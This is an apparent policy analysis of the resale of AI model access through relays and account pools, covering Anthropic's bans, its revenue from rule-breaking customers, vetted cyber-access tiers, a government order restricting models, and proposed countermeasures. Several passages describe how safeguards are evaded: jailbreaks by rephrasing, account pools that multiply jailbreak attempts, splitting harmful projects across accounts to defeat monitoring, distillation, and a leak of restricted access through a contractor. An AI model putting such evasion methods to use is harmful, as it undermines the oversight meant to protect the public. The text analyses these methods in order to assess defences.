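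Large institutions in Hong Kong comply with the rules without having to be caught. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*, citing the Financial Times, that in June the American bank removed Claude from the tools it approves for its Hong Kong staff because of the licensing terms. A bank has lawyers and a reputation to protect, so the terms alone were enough. A freelance designer there has less to lose and may keep using Claude until Anthropic detects her.

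Companies that buy Claude through a cloud platform fall between these two cases. On September 24, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported a wave of Claude bans among customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in China (雷峰网, *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」*). The bans suggest that enforcement had begun to reach a route that Chinese firms had treated as safer.

Many people in mainland China have used Claude for years without a ban. Huxiu collected stories about users who had set up several accounts in the same way, only to have some banned and others left open. One person received a ban notice after not logging in for more than six months. These stories are a poor sample, because people are more likely to post about a ban than about an account that works normally. But they do suggest that a user in China cannot predict what will happen to her account, and so has little reason to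 think that good behavior will protect it.

Unpredictable bans can also drive people toward worse sellers. In 2024 one Chinese user recovered an old account on appeal, then wrote that from then on he only dared to use relays. Anthropic could follow his activity over time on his own account, but not through a relay. If many users reacted as he did, the number of bans would rise and Anthropic would know less about the people who still use its model.

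### What OpenAI and Google disclose

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to publish regular totals of bans, appeals and reversals like Anthropic's. No AI Lockout's *Public Data*, a campaign page that collects several platforms' official disclosures about account restrictions, warns that some of them are not directly comparable.

OpenAI describes individual cases. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and says that the operators were after the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models. They manipulated their own exchanges with the models, and did not break the reasoning's encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. An account like this explains one operation much better than a half-yearly total could, but it does not show how many ordinary customers lost their accounts in the same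 months, or how many got them back.

For Google, much of the public evidence comes from complaints. In *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer writes that the company disabled his service, without an email or grace period, for breaking its terms. He had used his subscription through outside software, and says that others who did so also lost service. Google may have been protecting its flat monthly fee, which becomes less profitable whether an enthusiast's software or a relay uses up the allowance. The thread shows that Google also bans paying customers, but it would be hard to estimate a rate from a forum thread that attracts angry customers.

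WIRED's June investigation, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, found that people in China could generally open and keep accounts with other Western services such as ChatGPT, and that Anthropic had arguably been more aggressive in closing their accounts. Anthropic's large ban count may reflect stricter enforcement as well as greater transparency. If OpenAI closes fewer accounts in unsupported regions, its users there are less likely to need a relay.

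Openness also carries a risk. Less than four hours after Anthropic described its defenses against distillation, a Chinese blogger pointed out that the company had also, to some extent, told ordinary users how to avoid a ban. Publishing counts and error rates would carry much less of this risk than publishing methods, so the risk is a weak excuse for withholding those figures.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

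On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator, a step toward selling shares to the public. The company estimated in the filing that customers it had found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms produced 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Revenue for the period was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7–2.3 billion. An amended filing on November 2 repeated the estimate.

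Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements in such a filing, which makes the number more credible than one in a blog post. It covers every kind of violation, from fraud and resale to use in an unsupported region, and appears to count everything rule-breaking customers paid, including for work that broke no rule. A Vedomosti headline attributed up to $2.3 billion to buyers of gray-market access, which would be true only if the gray market accounted for every violation and the top of the range were correct. Huxiu's writer thinks Chinese users clearly contributed a considerable part, but gives no figure. The estimate may also understate rule-breaking, since it leaves out customers Anthropic has not caught.

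If each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of the year had paid for one month of the $20 plan, they would have brought in $228 million, between a tenth and a seventh of the total. Most of them probably paid nothing. This calculation is rough, because the periods don't match exactly and some accounts paid for longer. Even so, a fairly small number of heavy spenders, such as businesses with large API bills, probably account for most of the 5–7%.

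Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement might affect its revenue and growth, but could not say when or by how much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) stresses that the estimate is not a forecast of loss. Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, up 47% from the second quarter. If flagged customers had accounted for 5% to 7% of that, revenue without them would have been $850 million to $1.2 billion lower, and growth would have been 36–39%. That is still fast growth, although investors pay close attention to a difference of that size.

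Anthropic probably saves money when it bans a relay that runs thousands of dollars' worth of use through a flat $200 plan, but it loses profit when it bans a company in an unsupported region that pays the full API price. It therefore has a financial motive to pursue such relays and to delay banning large customers who pay full price. The filing does not show that it has ever delayed a ban for this reason.

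The pressure to keep rule-breakers who pay also changes with demand. Anthropic arranges its long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and buys more expensive short-term capacity when it runs out. While capacity is short, banning one customer leaves room for another. If growth slowed, the company would have to pay for unused capacity, and its purchase and lease commitments come to $895.4 billion, largely for computing and infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could squeeze its margins if demand weakened, since its customers can leave at any time. Rule-breakers who pay on time would be hardest to give up in that situation. Anthropic already had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

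Anthropic had admitted the conflict two weeks before the filing. It said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At Claude Opus 4.6's March price of $5 per million input tokens, each trillion tokens would be worth at least $5 million. Defenses are expensive and illicit distillers pay for what they use, so in Anthropic's view the industry's incentives favor doing nothing. It urged other providers to build similar defenses, because distillers can otherwise move to a model with weaker ones.

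Anthropic also has reasons to turn this revenue away. Distillers help to train Claude's competitors, so serving them may cost Anthropic far more later than they pay now. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives its directors legal room to refuse profitable customers but does not specify how many to refuse.

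A ban may also cost Anthropic less revenue than it appears to. When the company closes a relay's account, the relay's customers often switch to another relay, and some of their money returns to Anthropic that way. If Anthropic closed many more accounts next year and its revenue hardly changed, one likely explanation would be that the people it had banned were still using Claude.

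## What resale does to tiered access

Region lists sort customers by location. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also sorted some customers by how thoroughly the companies had vetted them, and gave those who passed stronger models or fewer restrictions. Tiered access exists because the same request can serve opposite purposes. An engineer and a thief can send identical requests to find a flaw in a bank's software, one to repair it and the other to break in. The provider therefore has to judge who is asking, but a relay hides the customer's identity from the provider.

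### Vetted programs for security work

Any customer can ask Claude to review code or patch known problems. Some security work triggers Anthropic's safeguards, and professionals who need to do it can apply for fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, introduced in October. All three include Mythos, the model family that Anthropic at first kept from the public because of its hacking ability.

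| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
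| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| API keys | Expire within seven days; not allowed from December 15, 2026 | Turned off | Turned off |

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to break into a system. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are off limits in every tier.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must name its testing team and the team's leader, prove it has an established security program, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent client work. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the US government. An earlier October version of Anthropic's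 *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for turning an organization down, including the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the organization to give access.

An individual can get Defense Access with much less. She needs a paid plan, a government ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of her security work.

Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on a client's behalf has to apply separately, and the client may receive the finished work but may not prompt the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let outsiders write their own prompts, so customers cannot get approval to run anything like a relay on vetted access. Anyone who serves others without permission can be removed from the program.

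OpenAI's program, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's August contract prohibits customers from sharing or selling access without written consent and holds them responsible for everything anyone does with their approved accounts and keys. If a violation leads a third party to make a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover it, without the usual cap on liability. A security firm that resold its access to someone who then attacked a hospital could have to pay for the damage.

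Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. A member can't copy the key and send it to buyers, as he could with a password. But the key doesn't show who wrote a request, so it offers little protection against a member who submits other people's requests himself.

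These checks also turn away people who may be entitled to access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a support worker told an applicant that the company did not allow retries or appeals and could not explain the result. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for OpenAI's program under its current name, says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

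There is less public information about vetted access for biology. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger cozypet, describes a planned Anthropic program that would give approved researchers the Fable 5 model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards on. The cyber program lifts the cyber safeguards and keeps the biology and chemistry ones, so a leaked cyber account should not help someone make a pathogen.

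### Staged releases and the June order

Providers also use tiers to release a new model gradually. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos so they could strengthen their security before others had a model with the same abilities. By October, individuals on ordinary paid plans could apply for a newer version.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through the same process faster. On June 26, OpenAI released it to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe this should become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration had approved a broad launch by July 8.

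While a provider limits a model to a short list of partners, a relay can sell it only if one of them leaks access. After a general launch, the relay can use any account in its pool. A staged release therefore gives defenders a head start of a few weeks or months.

The government's role in these releases is partly secret. An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their most advanced models before release. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's later actions effectively turned this into licensing. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that the framework is still unpublished and that it is unclear which models it covers. Outsiders also cannot tell whether it requires precautions against resale.

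The government imposed its strictest limit on June 12, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it withdrew both models from everyone. Mythos 5 partly returned on June 26, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

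Anthropic's region rules depend on location, while the order depended on citizenship. A Chinese engineer living in Toronto could use Claude under the region rules but not Fable under the order. The order allowed an American living in Shanghai to use Fable, but the region rules did not allow them to use Claude. Anthropic could have checked passports to learn its customers' nationality, but most had never faced an identity check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Even universal passport checks would not have stopped the relays, because a relay with accounts in Americans' names would still have met the rule on paper. American identities would probably cost more to borrow than Indonesian ones, though.

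The government's reasons are disputed. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, then took their findings to the White House. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed source who said the order also reflected suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The White House has not confirmed this, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the government never mentioned China in their discussions, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche la Cina ha avuto accesso a Mythos di Anthropic?*

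The two explanations call for different remedies. A nationality rule might have kept a Chinese group out, but it would not have stopped an American from rephrasing the same question. The dispute ended with a remedy for the rephrasing. Anthropic (2026) says it worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the behavior in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model handles it instead of Fable.

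The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count, and a chatbot user has only potential access to answers that do not exist yet. The department had also rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for the models themselves.

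### Which safeguards survive a shared account

Only some safeguards depend on attribution, a provider's ability to tie a request to the person who made it. A provider has to know who a customer is to vet them, but it only has to read a dangerous request to block it.

| Safeguard | What the provider needs to know | What happens when strangers share an account |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | What the request asks for | Still works |
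| Filter on each request | What the request asks for | Still works |
| Vetting | Who is asking | Covers the account holder only |
| Ban | Who is asking | Closes the account; its users can move |
| Review of one user's requests over time | Which requests belong together | Mixes several people's work or sees only part of one person's |
| Search for patterns across accounts | What many requests have in common | Finds repetition; can miss varied requests |

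When a relay really sells Claude, the operator passes on the request, but inference, which means running a trained model to produce an answer, still happens on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Claude can still refuse the request, and filters can still block it. Such safeguards were enough to make Zhipu abandon its attempt on Fable. Qian argues that monitoring fails because the relay operator, not the American company, controls inference, but that is wrong for these relays.

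Qian's claim is true when the operator substitutes a model he runs himself. He can then remove any safeguard he likes, but his customer is no longer using Claude. If Claude is too dangerous to give that customer, the substitution helps keep Claude from him.

Her argument about attribution is stronger, because a relay does hide who is asking. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days partly to detect abuse spread over several requests. Someone might ask ten harmless-looking questions in separate conversations that together amount to a plan for an attack. A reviewer can read the questions together if they all come from one account, but a relay may send them through ten.

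A single long conversation is easier for the provider to follow. The customer's software resends the history, so the provider can read it even if the relay changes accounts halfway through.

Anthropic can also look for patterns across accounts without knowing who owns them. According to Qian, its Clio system found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write search-engine spam. She thinks this method would work much less well against an attacker who divided a project into varied, harmless-looking parts. The distillation cases support her view, since repetition exposed some companies but would not have exposed the questions Moonshot forwarded.

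Content safeguards also become somewhat less effective when users can easily replace banned accounts. Anthropic says it probably can't currently prevent all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It tries to keep them narrow or hard to develop, and to catch successful ones quickly. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. Someone who loses their only account after five attempts has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who can make 1,000 attempts through a pool of accounts has about a 63% chance.

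This exaggerates the danger, since a filter that blocks a prompt once will often block similar ones. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, whichever account sends them. Relay operators lose an account when a customer gets it banned, so they have a reason to drop that customer, although there is no public evidence that they do.

A reseller can also sell one successful jailbreak to many buyers, as Storm-2139 did when it sold tools for making prohibited images along with stolen access. Content safeguards still work when an account is shared, but a skilled attacker can sometimes get past them, and resale lets unskilled customers use the same jailbreak.

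Tiered access makes attribution more important because the provider relaxes some content safeguards for customers it trusts. If a Red Team account ended up in a relay's pool, anyone who paid the relay could have Claude write many exploits that it would refuse to write through an ordinary account in the same pool.

### What it costs to get in

A simple model shows why resale threatens some tiers much more than others:

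Entry cost per user = cost of the account ÷ number of users it serves before the provider closes it.

An account's cost includes registration, the subscription, and any payment to the person who lends an identity. Suppose a relay pays $50 for a Claude account that a villager has verified, within the $30 to $80 that sellers quote. If 20 customers use the account before Anthropic closes it, each has to cover $2.50. If better detection lets Anthropic close it after only five customers, each has to cover $10.

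That increase hurts regular customers most. If the relay had to replace the account every week, each of the five would pay about $43 a month, while someone who needed the model for one afternoon would pay $10 once. So faster bans on mass-market accounts discourage a student who uses Claude every day more than a criminal who needs a single answer.

An account tied to a named institution costs far more to borrow. Suppose a tester at a security firm earns $150,000 a year and has one of its Red Team seats. If she saw a 50% chance of being caught by her employer and losing a year's pay, she would want at least $75,000 to lend her access. If three people used it before Anthropic or her employer noticed, each would have to pay at least $25,000.

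| Illustrative account | Cost of the account | Users before closure | Entry cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market, slow detection | $50 | 20 | $2.50 |
| Mass-market, fast detection | $50 | 5 | $10 |
| Institutional seat, careless review | $15,000 | 10 | $1,500 |
| Institutional seat, close review | $75,000 | 3 | $25,000 |

The $15,000 figure is based on the tester seeing only a 10% chance of losing a year's pay. Even then, a buyer would pay 150 times as much as the customer of a relay whose accounts Anthropic closes quickly.

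The tester's price is high because she could lose her career, and her firm could lose its clients and contract. A villager paid to verify an account loses nothing when Anthropic closes it. Institutional accounts are also hard to replace. A relay can buy another $50 account the same day, but a firm that loses its access has to persuade Anthropic to trust it again.

The seat limits also make resale more visible. A dozen strangers can easily hide among millions of ordinary accounts, but a team of 25 would have to explain a sudden jump to the traffic of a relay. If an organization on Anthropic's own API platform exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra people. Everyone the team adds must belong to the group it named in its application.

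Defense Access for individuals lies between the two kinds of account, probably closer to the mass-market one. It relies mainly on an identity check and a description of the applicant's work. If the holder wanted $500 for the risk of losing the account and five people shared it, each would pay $100. Anthropic limits what a buyer would gain by allowing defensive work on this tier but not the writing of new exploits. However, an individual has no employer to notice unusual use, so detection depends almost entirely on Anthropic.

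### Leaks from the upper tiers

In the model, people lend access for money, but the best-documented leak from an upper tier apparently involved no payment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor with access to Anthropic's systems, and the group used that access to find Mythos. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

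The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a contractor and had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems. Punto Informatico reports that the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered it. By contrast, Anthropic took less than two hours to close some accounts it suspected of distillation. A few quiet users inside an approved company's systems may attract less attention than a busy relay, so Anthropic may review institutional accounts less closely than the last row of the table assumes.

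David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen". Only about 40 companies had Mythos, but he estimated that thousands of their employees could probably use it. If 3,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. For a single team of 25 it would be 2.5%, but for a hundred such teams it would be 92%. Small teams make leaks easier to trace, but a large program will probably still have them.

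Lindner also concluded that if a random chat group could get into Mythos, China must already have breached it. He was guessing at what a capable government would do and offered no evidence of a Chinese breach.

A leak to a few friends is also very different from a market. No public report appears to describe a relay selling places in either company's vetted program. Sellers advertise ordinary Claude accounts openly, but they would have good reason to keep an offer of vetted access quiet. Even an advertisement would be weak evidence of real access, because a relay that claimed to sell Mythos could be serving a cheaper model.

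### Ordinary customers and dangerous ones

Qian sees the trade as a preview of more dangerous misuse. She argues that a programmer who gets around a regional block uses essentially the same methods that a terrorist might use to get a model's help with a biological weapon without leaving a trail. The comparison matters even though most relay customers are harmless, because those customers make entry cheap by paying for the accounts, the servers and the replacements after each ban. In the example above, a malicious customer pays $2.50 because 19 other people share the cost.

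A terrorist in a supported country can already open an account in his own name. A relay would hide him from the provider but not from the relay's operator, who might also be serving a much weaker model than the one he paid for. Even if he reached Claude, its biology safeguards would still apply to every request.

Small obstacles probably matter more to casual misusers, who are impulsive and impatient. Someone curious about breaking into a neighbor's computer may give up if he has to find a seller and trust them with money. Qian agrees that blocks raise the cost of access but doubts that they stop determined users. On the figures above, a mass-market block adds only a few dollars, so it does little to deter anyone who has already found a relay. The institutional tiers, at $1,500 or more, would deter many quite determined people.

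The published cases of abuse through resold access are serious, but much less so than Qian's example. They include the false dating profiles that a Chinese studio ran on Claude and the sexual images in Microsoft's lawsuit. These cases show that abusive customers use resellers, but they are a poor guide to how many do, because providers publish only the cases they detect and choose to describe.

The danger of resale also depends on what a person can get without an account. Anyone can download an open model and run it outside its developer's bans and filters. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American review framework relies on companies to submit closed models voluntarily and does not restrict open models after their release. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and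 Alibaba's Qwen.

Experts disagree about how far ahead the restricted models are. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to lift its order against Anthropic, writing that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many of them said they regularly used other models, including open ones, for security work. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. His account does not compare Mythos with other models, so it does not contradict the letter. If open models can do much the same, a leaked Mythos account adds little danger, but if they cannot, a reseller could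 charge a great deal for access to one of the few accounts.

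## Ways to tighten or open access, and what each costs

A regional restriction bars everyone in an unsupported region from using a model, so it fails a little every time a student in Wuhan gets help with her code through a relay. A safety tier fails only when a dangerous ability reaches someone who should not have it, and her questions don't come near that. A measure that does a lot to enforce the regional restriction may therefore do almost nothing for the safety tier, and vice versa.

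Nobody has tested most of the proposals against a working gray market, so the judgments in the table are rough.

| Measure | Acts on | Region line | Safety tier | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for all users | Supply of accounts | Some help | Little help | Honest users; people who lend identities |
| Identity checks for upper tiers | Borrowed or false credentials | No help | Strong help | Applicants |
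| Keys tied to a device or organization | Stolen and shared keys | Little help | Some help | Developers |
| Checks by cloud platforms and resellers | Corporate route | Some help | Some help | Cloud companies and their foreign customers |
| Smaller price gaps and free credits | Relays' margins | Some help | Little help | Heavy subscribers and start-ups |
| Shared abuse signals | Account pools that move between providers | Some help | Some help | Wrongly flagged users |
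| Verifiable routing | The relay operator's power over traffic | No help | No help | Relay operators |
| Distillation bills | Laboratories and account suppliers | Some help | Little help | Listed firms and those that deal with them |
| Lawful service in blocked regions | Demand for relays | Gives up part of it | Some indirect help | Providers |

### Identity checks for everyone, or for a few

If Anthropic verified every user's identity, sellers who register accounts in bulk would need an identity document and a person's face for each account. One seller puts the price of using a villager's face at about $14. That would add 70 cents per customer if twenty relay customers shared the account, or $2.80 if five did. Universal checks would probably end the resale of $5 trial credits, but a relay that fills $200 subscriptions with customers could absorb the expense.

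They would also enlarge the trade in borrowed identities. Sellers would need 114,000 faces in six months to replace 1% of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, and they could reuse each face for bank fraud. Better detection of forgeries might make this worse by pushing sellers to hire real people instead of faking them. Detecting AI-made faces would not be enough, since SecurityLab reports that 76.5% of the attempts Persona studied did not involve AI-generated images.

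Universal identity checks would reduce honest users' privacy. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a change, due to take effect in July, under which Anthropic may ask for a template of the user's facial geometry as well as an ID and a selfie. A company spokesperson said this applied to a small group whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Users have criticized how long Persona keeps data, and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. A universal check would make the same demand of people who want to ask about an illness without identifying themselves.

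Mistakes also matter more at scale. EconoTimes reports that some Claude users who were asked for a second ID could not change the document type they had chosen, and that support pages kept redirecting them. If a check wrongly rejected one honest person in 200, it would shut 500,000 people out of a service with 100 million users. Among 1,000 applicants to an upper tier, it would reject five, and staff could phone each of them.

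The case for identity checks is much stronger in the upper tiers, where the provider also learns the applicant's employer and the employer has something to lose. They do less to enforce regional restrictions, because a passport does not show where its holder lives.

### Keys that work in only one place

A provider could tie an API key to a chip in one machine, or accept it only from the customer's own servers, so that a thief who found the key in published code could not sell access with it. OpenAI's physical passkeys and Anthropic's restrictions on API keys in its cyber program already apply this idea to vetted customers.

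Tying API keys to specific servers would do little to stop a relay that registers its own accounts, since the operator would tie the keys to his own server. It would also be a nuisance for developers, because much of their software runs on rented machines that start and stop during the day. That inconvenience seems reasonable for a security firm with access to Mythos, but hard to justify for a student with a weather app.

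### Cloud platforms and resellers as checkpoints

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies behind the September advisory listed three routes that Chinese laboratories use: the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, and aggregators that automatically obscure details about the user. When access goes through a cloud company or an aggregator, that company holds the customer's records instead of the provider. Requiring cloud companies and authorized resellers to establish who their customers are, and who controls them, would add a check where the provider has the least information about customers.

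Such a duty would apply to the cases that Free Press Journal describes, in which Chinese firms allegedly reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's Azure. It would not cover ByteDance's engineers, who paid with their own cards. Relays would ignore it, so it would work only on the last law-abiding company in a chain. It could also help a safety tier, because after an attack the provider could identify which cloud customer had sent the requests.

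Industry groups have complained about the burden on cloud companies, and Just Security calls their concerns legitimate. Putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology, would require cloud companies, API intermediaries and model platforms to screen for it and its affiliates. A large cloud company already has staff who do this for sanctions, but an aggregator with five employees might find it easier to refuse all foreign customers, including a Vietnamese firm that merely has a Chinese investor. OpenAI started screening outside services in November without waiting for a law.

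### Taking away the discount

A relay that charges one yuan per dollar of tokens has to get $1,400 of usage out of a $200 subscription to break even. If the provider capped the plan at $1,000 of usage, the relay would need to charge 20 cents per dollar, or 1.4 yuan, which is still 80% below the official price. Cutting the discount to about 40% would take a cap of roughly $330. Many programmers who use the plan heavily and legitimately would hit that cap and might move to a competitor.

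Free credits are easier to cut, though an honest start-up that depends on a $25,000 grant would suffer along with the resellers.

As these sources run out, relays might rely more on stolen keys, bad payment cards and model substitution. Prices could then stay low while key owners paid the charges and buyers received a worse model. Higher prices would also do little to deter an attacker who wants a single exploit.

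### Comparing notes, and degrading answers

A relay that loses its Claude accounts can sell more access to GPT or Gemini the next day. U.S. agencies said in their advisory that Chinese companies spread their work across providers so that no single provider sees all of it, and they called for model developers, cloud companies and aggregators to share information. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies did not say who would organize this or what legal protection participants would have.

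Antitrust law is the main obstacle to AI companies sharing information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but they share little about distillation because they are unsure what competitors may lawfully exchange, according to an April Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. Just Security's contributor thinks that narrow exchanges of security data would probably survive a legal challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will slow them down. The contributor's organization, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity.

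Sharing ban lists would also spread mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in half a year. If three companies had acted on the same list, each of those 42,000 people could have lost three services and had to appeal three times. The companies could limit the damage by sharing network addresses and payment patterns instead of names, and by telling one another when they reverse a ban.

Another of the agencies' recommendations is riskier for honest users. They suggested that providers secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, for example with less reasoning, since a distiller who knew about the downgrade would find a way round it. They wanted providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. SecureWorld notes that a heavy business user can look like a distiller, and that customers may now wonder whether their own answers have got worse. If a provider degraded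 a whole account pool, the relay's ordinary customers would also get worse answers, and they would be no more likely to notice than when a relay swaps the model.

### Answers a customer can verify

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) describes a relay called AEGIS whose operator cannot read or change customers' messages. The code that handles messages runs in an enclave, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into. The processor issues a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the code in the enclave. A small program on the customer's computer compares that fingerprint with the published code's and sends nothing until they match. The operator still chooses the account and counts the tokens, but sees only encrypted text.

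In tests, four attacks, including altering a command on its way to the customer's machine and stealing credentials, worked on an ordinary relay but failed on AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds to each request. Customers have to trust 851 lines of code, few enough for an outsider to check. In a test with ten planted violations of the security rules in that code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the scheme depends on the processor's own security.

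The enclave forwards each request unchanged and only to destinations fixed in its code. If those destinations were all official services, the operator should not be able to send a Claude customer's question to Qwen.

A provider could achieve part of this by signing its answers, so that customers could confirm that Claude wrote them and nobody edited them. Xie and colleagues designed their system to work without the provider because customers cannot count on its cooperation. Anthropic would have little reason to certify answers sold by resellers it is trying to shut down. Signatures would also let anyone buying logs verify that the transcripts were genuine.

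Verifiable routing protects buyers and researchers who would otherwise publish findings about the wrong model. It gives the provider no new information, since AEGIS sends it an ordinary request from an account in the pool. It could even make misuse harder to trace, because an operator who cannot read customers' messages cannot drop one who asks for malware or give that customer's logs to the police. But the operator would also have no conversations to sell to a laboratory. Relays that make money from logs would presumably not adopt it, while lawful aggregators could use it to win customers.

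### Bills before Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act 43–0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Besides the public list and the optional sanctions, the bill would have a government committee vote on adding laboratories and suppliers of fraudulent accounts to the Entity List. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill because it sees distillation as a way around the controls on chips.

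IAPS also supports the bill but wants amendments, including a study of the legal barriers to cooperation between companies and a ban on federal agencies using models from the firms the bill covers. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) worries that the bill could discourage legitimate research. An academic who sends a model 100,000 prompts to measure its biases can look a lot like a distiller.

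Senators of both parties introduced a similar bill in August (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *BLADE Act*, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to publish a guide to detecting and stopping extraction, and the department would need model owners' consent to disclose what they told it.

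A milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers of open models. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, thinks China can stay six to 12 months behind American companies while spending 5–10% as much.

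Sanctions would hurt Alibaba, which does business worldwide. They would have less effect on relays. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues studied, and a seller paid through Alipay does not need an American bank. The account suppliers are better targets if they use phone, card or hosting companies that fear American penalties. Legal action can also unsettle a network of resellers, as Microsoft's lawsuit did.

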